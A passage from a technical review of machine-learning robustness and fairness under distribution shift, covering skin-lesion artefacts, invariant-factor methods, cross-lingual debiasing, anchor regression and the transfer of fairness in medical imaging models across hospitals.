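The explanation is plausible, but Bissoto and colleagues formed it after seeing the results, and four collections are too few to test it. The collections also differ in their cameras, patients and mix of lesions. Hair appears in all four, so it can't explain why they gave different results. Derm7pt-Clinical fits the explanation poorly, because group DRO helped there at high training bias despite the unfamiliar rulers.

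The explanation also fits group DRO better than it fits the full procedure. The full procedure replaces the background with random pixels, so a ruler outside the lesion should make no difference, even if its style is unfamiliar. On PH2, the random pixels should have helped by covering the dark corners. Instead, the full procedure did worse than ERM on PH2 and on both Derm7pt collections.

Bissoto and colleagues favor the explanation that the background held other weak spurious cues that happened to work in the new collections too. If so, the scores of ERM and group DRO on the original images were inflated. The noise could instead be a distribution shift itself, since the networks never saw such backgrounds in training, but they consider this unlikely because the same noise gave their best results on ISIC2019.

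The ISIC2019 results are weak evidence that the noise itself is harmless. On the most biased test, covering the artefacts helped so much that it could have hidden any harm from the noise. On the less biased tests, noise backgrounds lowered performance. Bissoto and colleagues again attribute this to the loss of spurious cues, but harm from the noise would also lower performance. A useful control would be to fill the background with plain skin colour, which would remove the same cues. A different score would then show that the choice of filling matters.

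Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *EPVT*, later worked on the same task with the same four external collections. They divided the ISIC2019 training images into five domains: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers and clean images. Their model is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each domain $m$, training produces a prompt $P^m$, a set of numbers that the network receives along with the patches. For a new image, a small additional network combines the prompts:

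$$P_{\text{adapted}} = \sum_{m=1}^{5} w_m P^m, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{5} w_m = 1.$$

EPVT therefore treats an unfamiliar image as a mixture of familiar conditions, rather than trying to discard all information about artefacts. Because one image can contain several artefacts, Yan and colleagues also trained the network on blends of images from different domains. The table gives AUC as a percentage, averaged over five random seeds. IRM stands for invariant risk minimisation.

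| Test collection | ERM | DRO | IRM | EPVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 82.6 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| Derm7pt-Clinical | 71.6 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| Derm7pt-Dermoscopic | 81.2 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

EPVT improved most on PH2 and PAD-UFES-20, the collections whose artefacts resemble those in the training data. It gained only 2.4 points on Derm7pt-Clinical, where ERM scored lowest. This pattern agrees with the explanation Bissoto and colleagues proposed, but it is not an independent test because it uses the same four collections. DRO differed from ERM by less than two points on every collection, which is close to the variation between seeds.

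EPVT's gains may also have other causes. Yan and colleagues added its parts one at a time, and the largest single improvement on PH2, from 85.0 to 89.3, came when they added image blending. Blending makes the training data more varied in many ways, so this improvement may not come from better handling of artefacts.

A training domain's name may not describe the property that makes it similar to the target images. Yan and colleagues found that Derm7pt-Clinical was closest to the dark-corner domain in the network's representation, and that domain's prompt received the highest weight. But Bissoto and colleagues had found that dark corners are rare in Derm7pt. The model may have matched the photographs on some other property that is common among training images with dark corners.

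### When no single rule extracts the factor

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. A factor can affect the data in the same way in every environment and still require a different extraction rule in each, as Gu, Liao and Cai (2026) show in *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS*. Their motivating example is hospital records, where a change of coding system, such as from ICD-9 to ICD-10, can give two patients with the same illness very different entries.

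They describe the measurements $X^{(e)}$ in environment $e$ as

$$X^{(e)} = B\,F_I^{(e)} + A^{(e)} F_H^{(e)} + U^{(e)}.$$

The invariant factors $F_I$ affect the measurements through the same matrix $B$ in every environment. The heterogeneous factors $F_H$ affect them through a matrix $A^{(e)}$ that can change between environments, and $U^{(e)}$ is noise. A misleading factor that looks different in each environment would be a heterogeneous factor.

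Their counterexample has five environments, five measurements, one invariant factor $F_1$, one heterogeneous factor $F_2$, and no noise. It does not specify the effect of $F_1$ or the choice of axes. In the version below, $F_1$ contributes equally to every measurement, and $F_2$ contributes to a different set of measurements in each environment.

| Environment | Measurement 1 | Measurement 2 | Measurement 3 | Measurement 4 | Measurement 5 |
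|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1$ | $F_1$ |
| 2 | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1$ | $F_1$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1$ |
| 3 | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1$ | $F_1$ | $F_1+F_2$ |
| 4 | $F_1$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1$ | $F_1$ |
| 5 | $F_1$ | $F_1$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1+F_2$ | $F_1+F_2$ |

Extracting $F_1$ is easy in any one environment. In environment 1, for example, measurement 4 equals $F_1$. A rule for all five environments would need fixed weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_5$ on the measurements that cancel $F_2$ everywhere. Each environment contributes one equation:

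$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Environment 1:}\quad & \phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3=0\\
\text{Environment 2:}\quad & \phi_1+\phi_4=0\\
\text{Environment 3:}\quad & \phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_5=0\\
\text{Environment 4:}\quad & \phi_2+\phi_3=0\\
\text{Environment 5:}\quad & \phi_3+\phi_4+\phi_5=0
\end{aligned}
$$

Environments 1 and 4 together give $\phi_1=0$, and environment 2 then gives $\phi_4=0$. Environment 3 gives $\phi_5=-\phi_2$, so environment 5 gives $\phi_3=\phi_2$. But environment 4 requires $\phi_3=-\phi_2$, so every weight must be zero, which means the only linear rule that removes $F_2$ in every environment also removes $F_1$.

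In the same example, a rule can work in every source environment and still fail in the target. Suppose environments 1 to 4 are the source and environment 5 is the target. Adding measurements 3 and 5 and subtracting measurement 2 gives exactly $F_1$ in all four source environments, but $F_1+2F_2$ in the target. A method that learns one linear projection from source data and applies it unchanged to the target can fail in the same way.

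ATLAS, Gu and colleagues' method, instead estimates a separate rule for each environment. It first finds the directions in which each environment's measurements vary most. It then keeps the directions common to all environments as the part due to $B$, and uses correlations within each environment to separate the invariant factors from the heterogeneous ones. ATLAS needs no labels, but it does need unlabelled data from a new environment to estimate the rule there.

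Gu and colleagues prove that this works in the noise-free case under two main structural conditions. The environments must share no directions other than those due to $B$, and the invariant factors must be uncorrelated with the heterogeneous ones within each environment. They point out that observed data cannot refute these conditions. The second condition is hard to meet when the heterogeneous factor is a spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds, which is misleading because it is correlated with the bird.

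Some heterogeneous factors are useful for prediction, but ATLAS cannot match them between environments from the measurements alone, so it also uses auxiliary labels, which are variables related to the same useful factors as the outcome. For rheumatoid arthritis, a language model extracted labels such as joint counts and markers of inflammation from doctors' notes.

Gu and colleagues trained models on visits from 2009 to 2018 to predict whether a patient's disease would be at least moderately active about a year later, then tested them on visits from 2019 to 2021. ATLAS had an average AUC of 0.630, compared with 0.600 for a version that used only the invariant factors and 0.497 for a standard regression on the original records. Results varied by year, and in 2020 the standard regression did better, at 0.573 against 0.554. Only 904 visits across all periods had the outcome label, so the yearly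 figures are uncertain.

### Aligning meanings when the numbers differ

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, make a related proposal for images. An encoder computes a representation of each image, which they divide into segments. They require each segment to have the same meaning in every domain, even if its numbers differ:

$$z^{(k)} = \psi_D^{(k)}\!\left(C^{(k)}\right).$$

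Here $C^{(k)}$ is an underlying factor such as the shape of a digit, $z^{(k)}$ is the segment that encodes it, and $\psi_D^{(k)}$ is an invertible conversion that can differ between domains $D$. The relation between the factor and the label must also stay the same across domains. This relation can change even when the factor's meaning does not. For example, a patient's sex means the same thing in every hospital's records but may predict a disease differently from one hospital to another.

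To choose segments, Cheng and Li first train a classifier on all of them. A segment is necessary if replacing it with the corresponding segment from another image usually makes correct predictions wrong. It is sufficient if correct predictions usually stay correct when all the other segments are replaced. Each segment's score depends on its worst results across the source domains, and a new classifier uses only the highest-scoring segments.

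This method trains one encoder to reconstruct images consistently, or uses a pretrained one, instead of estimating the conversion for each domain as ATLAS does. The theory assumes that the segments are aligned, but its definition of alignment is too weak to guarantee correct predictions. For example, a segment could record stroke thickness on a scale from 1 to 10 in one domain and from 10 to 1 in another. This meets the definition because the meaning is the same and the conversion is invertible, but a classifier trained on the first scale would make errors on the second.

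The replacement test, like editing a chest drain out of an X-ray, shows only what the classifier uses. Cheng and Li conclude that the chosen segments are also reliable by assuming that the link between spurious factors and labels varies between domains.

They trained models on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast handwritten digits, then tested them on rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned ones. They reported an average accuracy on the new domains of 87.4% with the three best segments, compared with 57.9% for ERM and 73.0% for the best competing method. On inverted digits, their method scored 85.4%, while ERM scored 9.8%, about chance for ten digits. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 91.4%.

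These results support the method as a whole, but accuracy does not directly show that the segments kept their meaning. For the digits, some of the gain may come from training the encoder to reconstruct images.

### The same bias in another language

In text, the factor can look almost completely different in the target. For example, English marks gender with "he" and "she", while German uses "er" and "sie". In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing a bias in one language also removes it in another. They applied five debiasing methods to mBERT, a model trained on Wikipedia text in many languages. They debiased it in English, French, German or Dutch, then tested each resulting model in all four languages.

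Reusens and colleagues tested for gender, racial and religious bias using CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. An unbiased model should prefer the more stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs. The researchers used three random samples of 40 pairs and translated them where no translation existed.

The best method was SentenceDebias, a form of erasure. It starts from a list of words associated with the bias, collects sentences containing those words, and creates copies with the words swapped, such as "she" for "he". It then finds the main directions in which the representations of these sentences vary and removes those directions from the model's final representation. Reusens and colleagues made a separate list for each language and asked native speakers to add words that had no direct English equivalent.

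The table shows how far the preference for stereotyped sentences was from 50%, in percentage points. Lower values are better.

| Test language | No debiasing | SentenceDebias in English | In French | In German | In Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| French | 11.1 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| German | 9.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 15.7 |

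For French, German and Dutch, debiasing in any of the other languages reduced the deviation. This suggests that mBERT represents the bias in partly the same directions in all four languages, even though the words differ. On average, the method reduced the deviation by 13%. Counterfactual data augmentation, which continues training on text with the words swapped, gave no improvement on average.

Debiasing in the test language did not always work best. Using French word lists made the French result worse, partly because the intervention overcorrected. The share of gender pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 50.8% to 46.7%, where 50% means no preference. English started closest to 50% and became worse in every case.

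How well the removal transferred also depended on the type of bias. When Reusens and colleagues applied SentenceDebias in English and tested in Dutch, the preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 56.3% to 49.6% for gender. For race it fell only from 65.8% to 65.0%, and for religion from 80.8% to 79.2%.

Small differences in the table should be read with caution, since one pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points in a sample of 40. The languages are closely related, and the stereotypes come from the United States, so the test could miss biases specific to French, German or Dutch. The test also measures preferences between sentences, not whether debiasing makes a classifier more accurate in another language.

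Later work on larger models shows that debiasing can transfer across languages but harm the models' other abilities. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned several models on English data and measured the effects across 20 languages. Training on text written to counter stereotypes reduced bias in other languages in nearly all cases. However, the models became much worse at answering questions and more often replied in the wrong language.

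Training the models to prefer harmless completions over harmful ones reduced toxicity in every model. For most models, the reduction was larger in languages that make up more of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text (the correlations were moderate, between 0.4 and 0.6 in absolute value). Whenever a reduction in bias or toxicity carried over to other languages, at least one measure of the model's ability to generate text in those languages got worse. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend intervening in the language people will use with the model, especially if there was little training data in that language.

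Another option is to align the languages before removing anything. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* that debiasing a model's representations directly has limited effect across languages. They used translated transcripts of TED talks to learn a common representation for English, French, German and Dutch, and applied two debiasing methods to it. This improved both overall debiasing and its transfer between languages. The approach needs translations to learn from, which may be a problem for languages with little text. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) reports finding no research specifically on debiasing in such languages.

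## Does it still work when the factor's link with the outcome changes?

The rulers in the skin-lesion collections look different in the source and the target, but even a factor that looks the same in both can cause errors if its distribution or its relation to the label has changed. For example, one hospital may treat older patients than another, and a disease that mostly affects old people in one place may be common among young people elsewhere. There is a guarantee of robustness to some of these changes for linear models, but not for medical images, and a model's fairness at one hospital has often been a poor guide to its fairness at others.

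### A guarantee of limited size

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a guarantee that covers changes up to a stated size. The method predicts a number $Y$ from inputs $X$ using coefficients $b$. During training, it also uses an *anchor* $A$, a variable that shifts the data but is not affected by them, such as the hospital or experimental batch.

Ordinary regression minimises the average squared error. Anchor regression first splits each error $Y - X^\top b$ into the part that the anchor predicts, written $P_A(Y - X^\top b)$, and the rest. If the anchor is the hospital, the first part is the average error at that hospital. The method then gives this part its own weight, $\gamma$:

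$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

$\mathrm{Id}$ leaves the error unchanged, so $\mathrm{Id}-P_A$ removes the anchor's part from it. With $\gamma = 1$, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger $\gamma$ penalises coefficients whose predictions are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another.

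Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any $b$, this objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. A shift $v$ adds an amount to the inputs, the outcome or hidden variables, and its effects then pass through the rest of the system. The set is

$$C^{\gamma} = \{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top\},$$

where the matrix $M$ records how strongly the anchor moves each variable. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the squared shift in every direction must be no larger than the right-hand side allows.

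The guarantee covers shifts only in directions where the anchor moves the data in the source, and only up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times their typical size there. In any other direction, the right-hand side is zero, and no value of $\gamma$ gives protection. The theorem also assumes that the variables affect one another in the same linear way in the source and the target. It covers a change in how common or how large a factor is, but not a change in how the factor relates to the outcome.

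### A case with one input

An example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows how this works. The anchor $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The hidden variable $H$ and the noise terms $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. But a high $X$ also suggests a high $H$, which raises $Y$ further, so ordinary regression gives $X$ a larger coefficient. For any coefficient $b$, the error is

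$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Only the first term depends on the anchor. The objective is therefore $(3-b)^2 + (1+\gamma)(1-b)^2 + 1$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^{\gamma} = \frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

The anchor regression coefficient is 1.67 for $\gamma = 1$ (ordinary regression) and 1.29 for $\gamma = 5$, and it approaches the causal coefficient as $\gamma$ grows. In the source, the anchor moves $X$ by 1 in either direction, so $\gamma = 5$ covers shifts of $X$ up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

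The table gives the expected squared error, calculated from these equations. In the second and third rows, a fixed shift replaces the anchor. In the last two rows, the anchor varies as it does in the source.

| Situation | Ordinary regression ($b=1.67$) | Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ ($b=1.29$) | Causal coefficient ($b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| $X$ shifted by 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
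| $X$ shifted by 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |
| $H$ shifted by 2 | 10.78 | 15.86 | 21.00 |
| $H$ lowers $X$ instead of raising it | 9.00 | 6.39 | 5.00 |

Anchor regression loses some accuracy on the source data, but its error stays at or below 4.43 for every shift of $X$ that the guarantee covers. Beyond that range its error keeps growing, and the causal coefficient has a lower error once the shift exceeds about 3.46.

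The guarantee does not cover a shift of $H$ at any strength, because the anchor does not move $H$ in this example. The protection increases error under such a shift, and ordinary regression has the lowest error of the three because its larger coefficient picks up more of the change in $H$.

In the last row, the link changes. $H$ now pushes $X$ and $Y$ in opposite directions, so the extra weight that regression gave to $X$ is misplaced. The error of anchor regression rises above 4.43. $X$ has the same distribution as in the source, so a researcher with only unlabelled target data could not detect the change.

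The causal coefficient does best in that row, but it is not always the safest choice. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor acts on the hidden variable, and the target shifts that variable. The causal coefficient then has a larger error than both ordinary regression and anchor regression, however strong the shift. A very large $\gamma$ leads to the causal coefficients when the anchor affects the outcome only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden variables, but not always. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a case in which anchor regression, with the environment as its anchor, does not reach them even as $\gamma$ grows without limit.

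### Equal error rates at one hospital

We don't have equations like these for deep networks that read medical images, so researchers have to test the networks on data from other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 images from Boston. The models covered four tasks and four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. For each pairing of task and attribute, they used six training methods, with 12 settings per method and three random seeds per setting.

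The six methods were ERM and five mitigation algorithms: resampling, group DRO, two forms of adversarial training (DANN and CDANN), and averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. The averaging is meant to improve generalisation and does not target any particular factor.

Yang and colleagues measured fairness as the gap in error rates between two groups of patients. For detecting a disease, they compared false-negative rates, the share of ill patients in each group whom the model misses. For recognising X-rays with no finding, they compared false-positive rates, because the harmful error in that task is calling an ill patient healthy.

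Mitigation worked well on new images from the source. In detecting an enlarged heart, ERM models had false-negative rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80–100 and those aged 18–40. Some models trained with group DRO or DANN closed this gap and had a similar AUC. The pattern held for other diseases and attributes, and in separate experiments on skin and eye images.

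### The same models at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Disease rates differed between collections. For example, a collapsed lung appeared in 3.4% of the Boston images and 28.4% of the SIIM images. The images themselves and the relation between attributes and disease also differed.

For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' results at the source with their results on the external data. Overall AUC correlated strongly in every case, but fairness did not. The fairness correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung with sex and race combined. It was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more, so in half of them a small fairness gap at the source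 was at best a weak sign of a small gap in the external data.

These correlations describe how the models rank, not whether an intervention transfers. Every model's gap could double at the new hospitals and the correlation could still be 0.98. A negative correlation means the models with smaller source gaps tended to have larger external ones, but it doesn't show that any particular method did worse than ERM. Some of the weak correlations may reflect noise, since models with nearly equal gaps are hard to rank.

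One example shows how a gap can open without any intervention. An ERM model trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, had almost equal false-positive rates for women and men when it looked for X-rays with no finding. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women, so the model wrongly called more ill women healthy. Yang and colleagues break the target gap into three parts:

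$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} = \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \text{change for women} - \text{change for men}.$$

The reported source gap is −0.1 points, with rises of 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. These figures add up to 3.0 instead of 3.2, and rounding can only just explain the difference. If the source gap was 0.1 with women higher, the sum is exactly 3.2, so the minus sign may come from subtracting in the other order. Either way, the model became worse for both sexes, and nearly all of the gap arose because it became much worse for women.

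### Choosing a model without target data

If the source gap is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight criteria that use only source data. They tested them in 42 settings, each a combination of external collection, task and attribute. In each setting, they kept the models whose AUC was close to that of the best ERM model and used each criterion to choose one. They then compared the chosen model's gap on the external data with the smallest gap that any of the models achieved there.

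Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller external gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest source gap. That information was measured by training a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the frozen representation. A separate comparison of six methods used the model with the smallest source gap for each method, and DANN had the smallest average external gap. This is direct evidence of transfer, because DANN did better than ERM on data from other hospitals.

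The result is an average over 42 settings, so there may not be an improvement for a particular disease at a particular hospital. Yang and colleagues report extremely small P values for these comparisons, one of them below $10^{-100}$, but the tests appear to treat 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same settings as separate observations. Drawing more resamples would make such P values smaller, so they don't show how large or reliable the advantage is.

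There is a plausible reason for the advantage. A model that can tell old patients from young ones can close the gap between them in the source data by treating them differently, but the right adjustment depends on how age and disease are related at that hospital. A model with little information about age cannot make this adjustment, so a change in that relation should affect it less. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also note that some attributes, such as sex in breast cancer, have a real effect on disease, and that removing all reliance on them would be a mistake.

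### Fairness and accuracy are different measures

A fairness gap is a difference between groups, so it does not measure how good the predictions are. Suppose one model misses 20% of the ill older patients and 10% of the ill younger ones, while another misses 25% of both. The second model has no gap, but it is worse for both groups. Yang and colleagues warn of this "leveling down", in which a method achieves equality by lowering performance.

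AUC can miss changes in error rates because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, while error rates also depend on the threshold in use. If the scores for women move up slightly at a new hospital, the overall ranking may barely change, but more women will cross the threshold. This may partly explain why AUC was much more predictable than fairness in the X-ray experiments.

Fairness can also conflict with calibration, so an intervention can transfer on one measure and fail on another. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the disease. For X-rays with no finding, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.45 for sex and race combined. The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which measure how well a model finds positive cases.

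### Why fairness fails to transfer

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, state what must stay the same for each measure of fairness to carry over. Let $V$ be the model's inputs, $A$ the attribute (no longer the anchor), $Y$ the label and $S$ the environment, which is either the source or the target. The gap in error rates stays the same if

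$$V \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid Y, A,$$

meaning that the inputs have the same distribution in both places among patients with the same attribute and the same label. For example, if X-rays of older patients with a collapsed lung look alike at both hospitals, a fixed model with a fixed threshold will miss the same share of them. Group DRO's guarantee rests on a similar assumption, that the examples within each group do not change.

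This condition allows the link between the attribute and the disease to change. If a disease becomes more common among the young, the false-negative gap between young and old may stay the same, even if overall accuracy changes. If the gap widens while the threshold stays the same, something must have changed within the groups. For example, the cameras may differ, or the patients may be more severely ill. In the CheXpert example, patients with a finding may have different diseases at the two hospitals.

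To find out what has changed, Schrouff and colleagues use a labelled sample from the target and a simplified causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others. Their test has three steps for each variable:

1. Identify the variable's direct causes in the graph.
2. Weight the source and target examples so that these causes have the same distribution in both.
3. Test whether the variable's average still differs. If it does, the environment affects that variable directly.

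The test can miss a change because two different distributions can have the same average. Its conclusions also depend on the graph, which the researcher has to supply. When Schrouff and colleagues ran the test on random splits of the same data, the false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%. The test also detected shifts they had created deliberately.

They applied it to a model that recognises skin conditions. The model was trained on 12,024 cases from two US states and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US data and 12.86 on the Colombian data.

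All three kinds of variable had changed, so none of the conditions for fairness to transfer held. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US data. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency between the two datasets. The inputs also differed between the datasets for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one type of growth in older women, the typical case had three photographs in the US data and five in the Colombian data.

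This can also happen within one hospital. In another experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients from general intensive care units and tested it on patients from cardiac units at the same medical centre. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The pattern of fairness by age also changed, even though the largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit. The model did relatively badly for patients aged 45–64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units.

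Neither experiment tests a mitigation method, so they show how fairness can change between places, but not how often a successful method stops working. They do show why adjusting for one link in the source data may not be enough. Rebalancing ages can deal with a changed relation between age and disease, but it cannot correct for differences between images of patients with the same age and disease.

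### Whether the model uses what it encodes

Demographic information in a model need not be harmful, even though models with less of it were found to do better elsewhere. A representation can contain a patient's age without the diagnosis depending on it, as Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. Their test varies how strongly a model encodes age and checks whether its fairness changes as a result.

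Brown and colleagues added a second output that predicts age and varied how it affected training, from rewarding the representation for containing age to penalising it for doing so, as adversarial training does. They trained five models at each of 25 strengths of this effect, giving 125 models per experiment. For each model, they measured the error in predicting age from the representation and how strongly the true and false positive rates varied with age.

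They ran this test on X-rays with fluid around the lungs, using three versions of the training data. In the original version, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. The difference was about 11 years in the biased version, and they removed it in the balanced version. The table gives the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness. A negative value means models with less age information tended to be fairer.

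| Training data | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The amount of age information in a model did not, on its own, reliably indicate fairness across these datasets. Among models that predicted age with similar average errors (8.5 to 9.5 years), performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. Only the models trained on biased data had learned to use age as a sign of disease.

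This fits with the results of Yang and colleagues, who compared models trained on the same data and found that those encoding less demographic information had smaller gaps, as in the biased version here. But the comparison can mislead when the training data differ, because a model that encodes a lot of age information may be fairer than one from another hospital that encodes less.

Brown and colleagues also found a case where age information did not seem to cause unfairness. Their skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Yet varying the age information had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, P = 0.075). The evidence that this case differs from the original X-ray data is modest, because they count a similar correlation there (−0.224) as a shortcut. Still, the result is a reason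 to run the test before removing age from a model. If age is not the cause, removing it could lower accuracy without making the model fairer.

These tests used images from the same collections as the training data, so they do not show whether reducing reliance on age helps at another hospital.

### Reversing the link inside one collection

Researchers can study a changed link without data from a second hospital by resampling the test images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* does this with chest X-rays from CheXpert. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading factor was sex. In training, 95% of the images followed one pairing of sex and diagnosis. The test sets removed or reversed this link, as with the handwritten digits.

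Most of the methods divide the representation into a part for the diagnosis and a part for sex, and penalise statistical dependence between the parts, using different measures such as distance correlation and mutual information. Rebalancing instead repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of predicting sex from the part used for the diagnosis or, for adversarial training, from the whole representation. Chance is 50% in every column.

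| Method | AUC, no link | AUC, reversed link | Accuracy in predicting sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79% | 46% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 64% | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 49% | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% |

ERM did slightly worse than chance when the link reversed. Rebalancing recovered almost all of the lost performance, although sex was still fairly easy to predict from the model's representation. Adding distance correlation to rebalancing removed much more of that information but raised AUC by only one point, less than the variation between runs. As in the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the model could contain information about the factor without depending on it much.

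The gains also depended on how strong the link was in training. On handwritten digits, the methods did not substantially improve performance until about 85% of the examples with one writing style had the same label. When the link is weaker, ERM may rely little on the factor, so there is little to remove.

These results look much better than those of Yang and colleagues, but they come from an easier test. Resampling changes how often each combination of sex and diagnosis occurs, while the images within each combination still come from the same source, so the condition stated by Schrouff and colleagues holds almost by design. At a new hospital, both the images and the link between sex and diagnosis can differ.

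### Correcting the scores instead of the representation

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats the problem as one of calibration. Its example is the chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. A normally trained model tends to match the average score of each group, patients with a drain and patients without one, to the share of that group with the disease. Patients with a drain therefore start from a higher score than patients without one, whatever their lungs look like.

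Their correction moves both groups to the same starting point. If $r$ is the model's score, $\pi_g$ the disease rate in group $g$ of the training data and $\pi^*$ a common rate, the corrected score $r'$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}.$$

For example, suppose that 75% of the training patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without a drain. One patient has a drain, and the rest of the image gives no evidence for or against a collapsed lung, so a calibrated score is 0.75. Another patient has no drain, but the appearance of the lung doubles the odds of collapse, so the score is 0.40. The model ranks the first patient higher even though the second has more evidence of collapse in the lung itself. If the correction assumes a rate of 50% in both groups, the scores become 0.50 and 0.67, and the second patient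 ranks higher.

Kina and Petersen estimated the correction from validation data. They tested it separately on *aligned* images, where the drain and the disease are both present or both absent, and on *misaligned* images, where only one is present. On CheXpert, a network trained with ERM had an AUC of 0.995 on aligned images and 0.23 on misaligned ones. After the correction, both were 0.73. On the SIIM collection, the correction raised the AUC on misaligned images from 0.50 to 0.73 but lowered it on aligned images from 0.99 to 0.89.

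They conclude that the network had learned useful signs of disease and that the fault was mainly in how its last layers combined them. The evidence for this is good, since the correction does not alter the network. But the correction seems to have gone too far with MedSigLIP, a large pretrained network that they left unchanged. The corrected AUC was 0.87 on misaligned images and 0.76 on aligned ones, which suggests that the absence of a drain now raises the score too much relative to its presence.

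The test sets were also small, at 100 images for each collection, and the drain labels for CheXpert came from a classifier. Kina and Petersen trained and tested on each collection separately, so they did not check whether a correction learned on one works on the other. The correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Their second method, which equalises average scores during training, does not need this information for new patients, but its misaligned AUC on SIIM was only 0.58 to 0.61. If the disease rates for patients with and without a drain at the new hospital are known, the correction formula could use them instead of a common rate, which would adapt the model to the target's correlations.

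The AUC figures don't measure how well the scores separate ill from healthy patients among those without a drain, who matter most for diagnosis. In the aligned and misaligned sets, every comparison between an ill and a healthy patient is between someone with a drain and someone without. A correction that preserves the order of scores within each of these two groups changes how the groups compare, but it cannot improve the ranking among patients without a drain.

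## Does robustness survive when the model is trained for another task?

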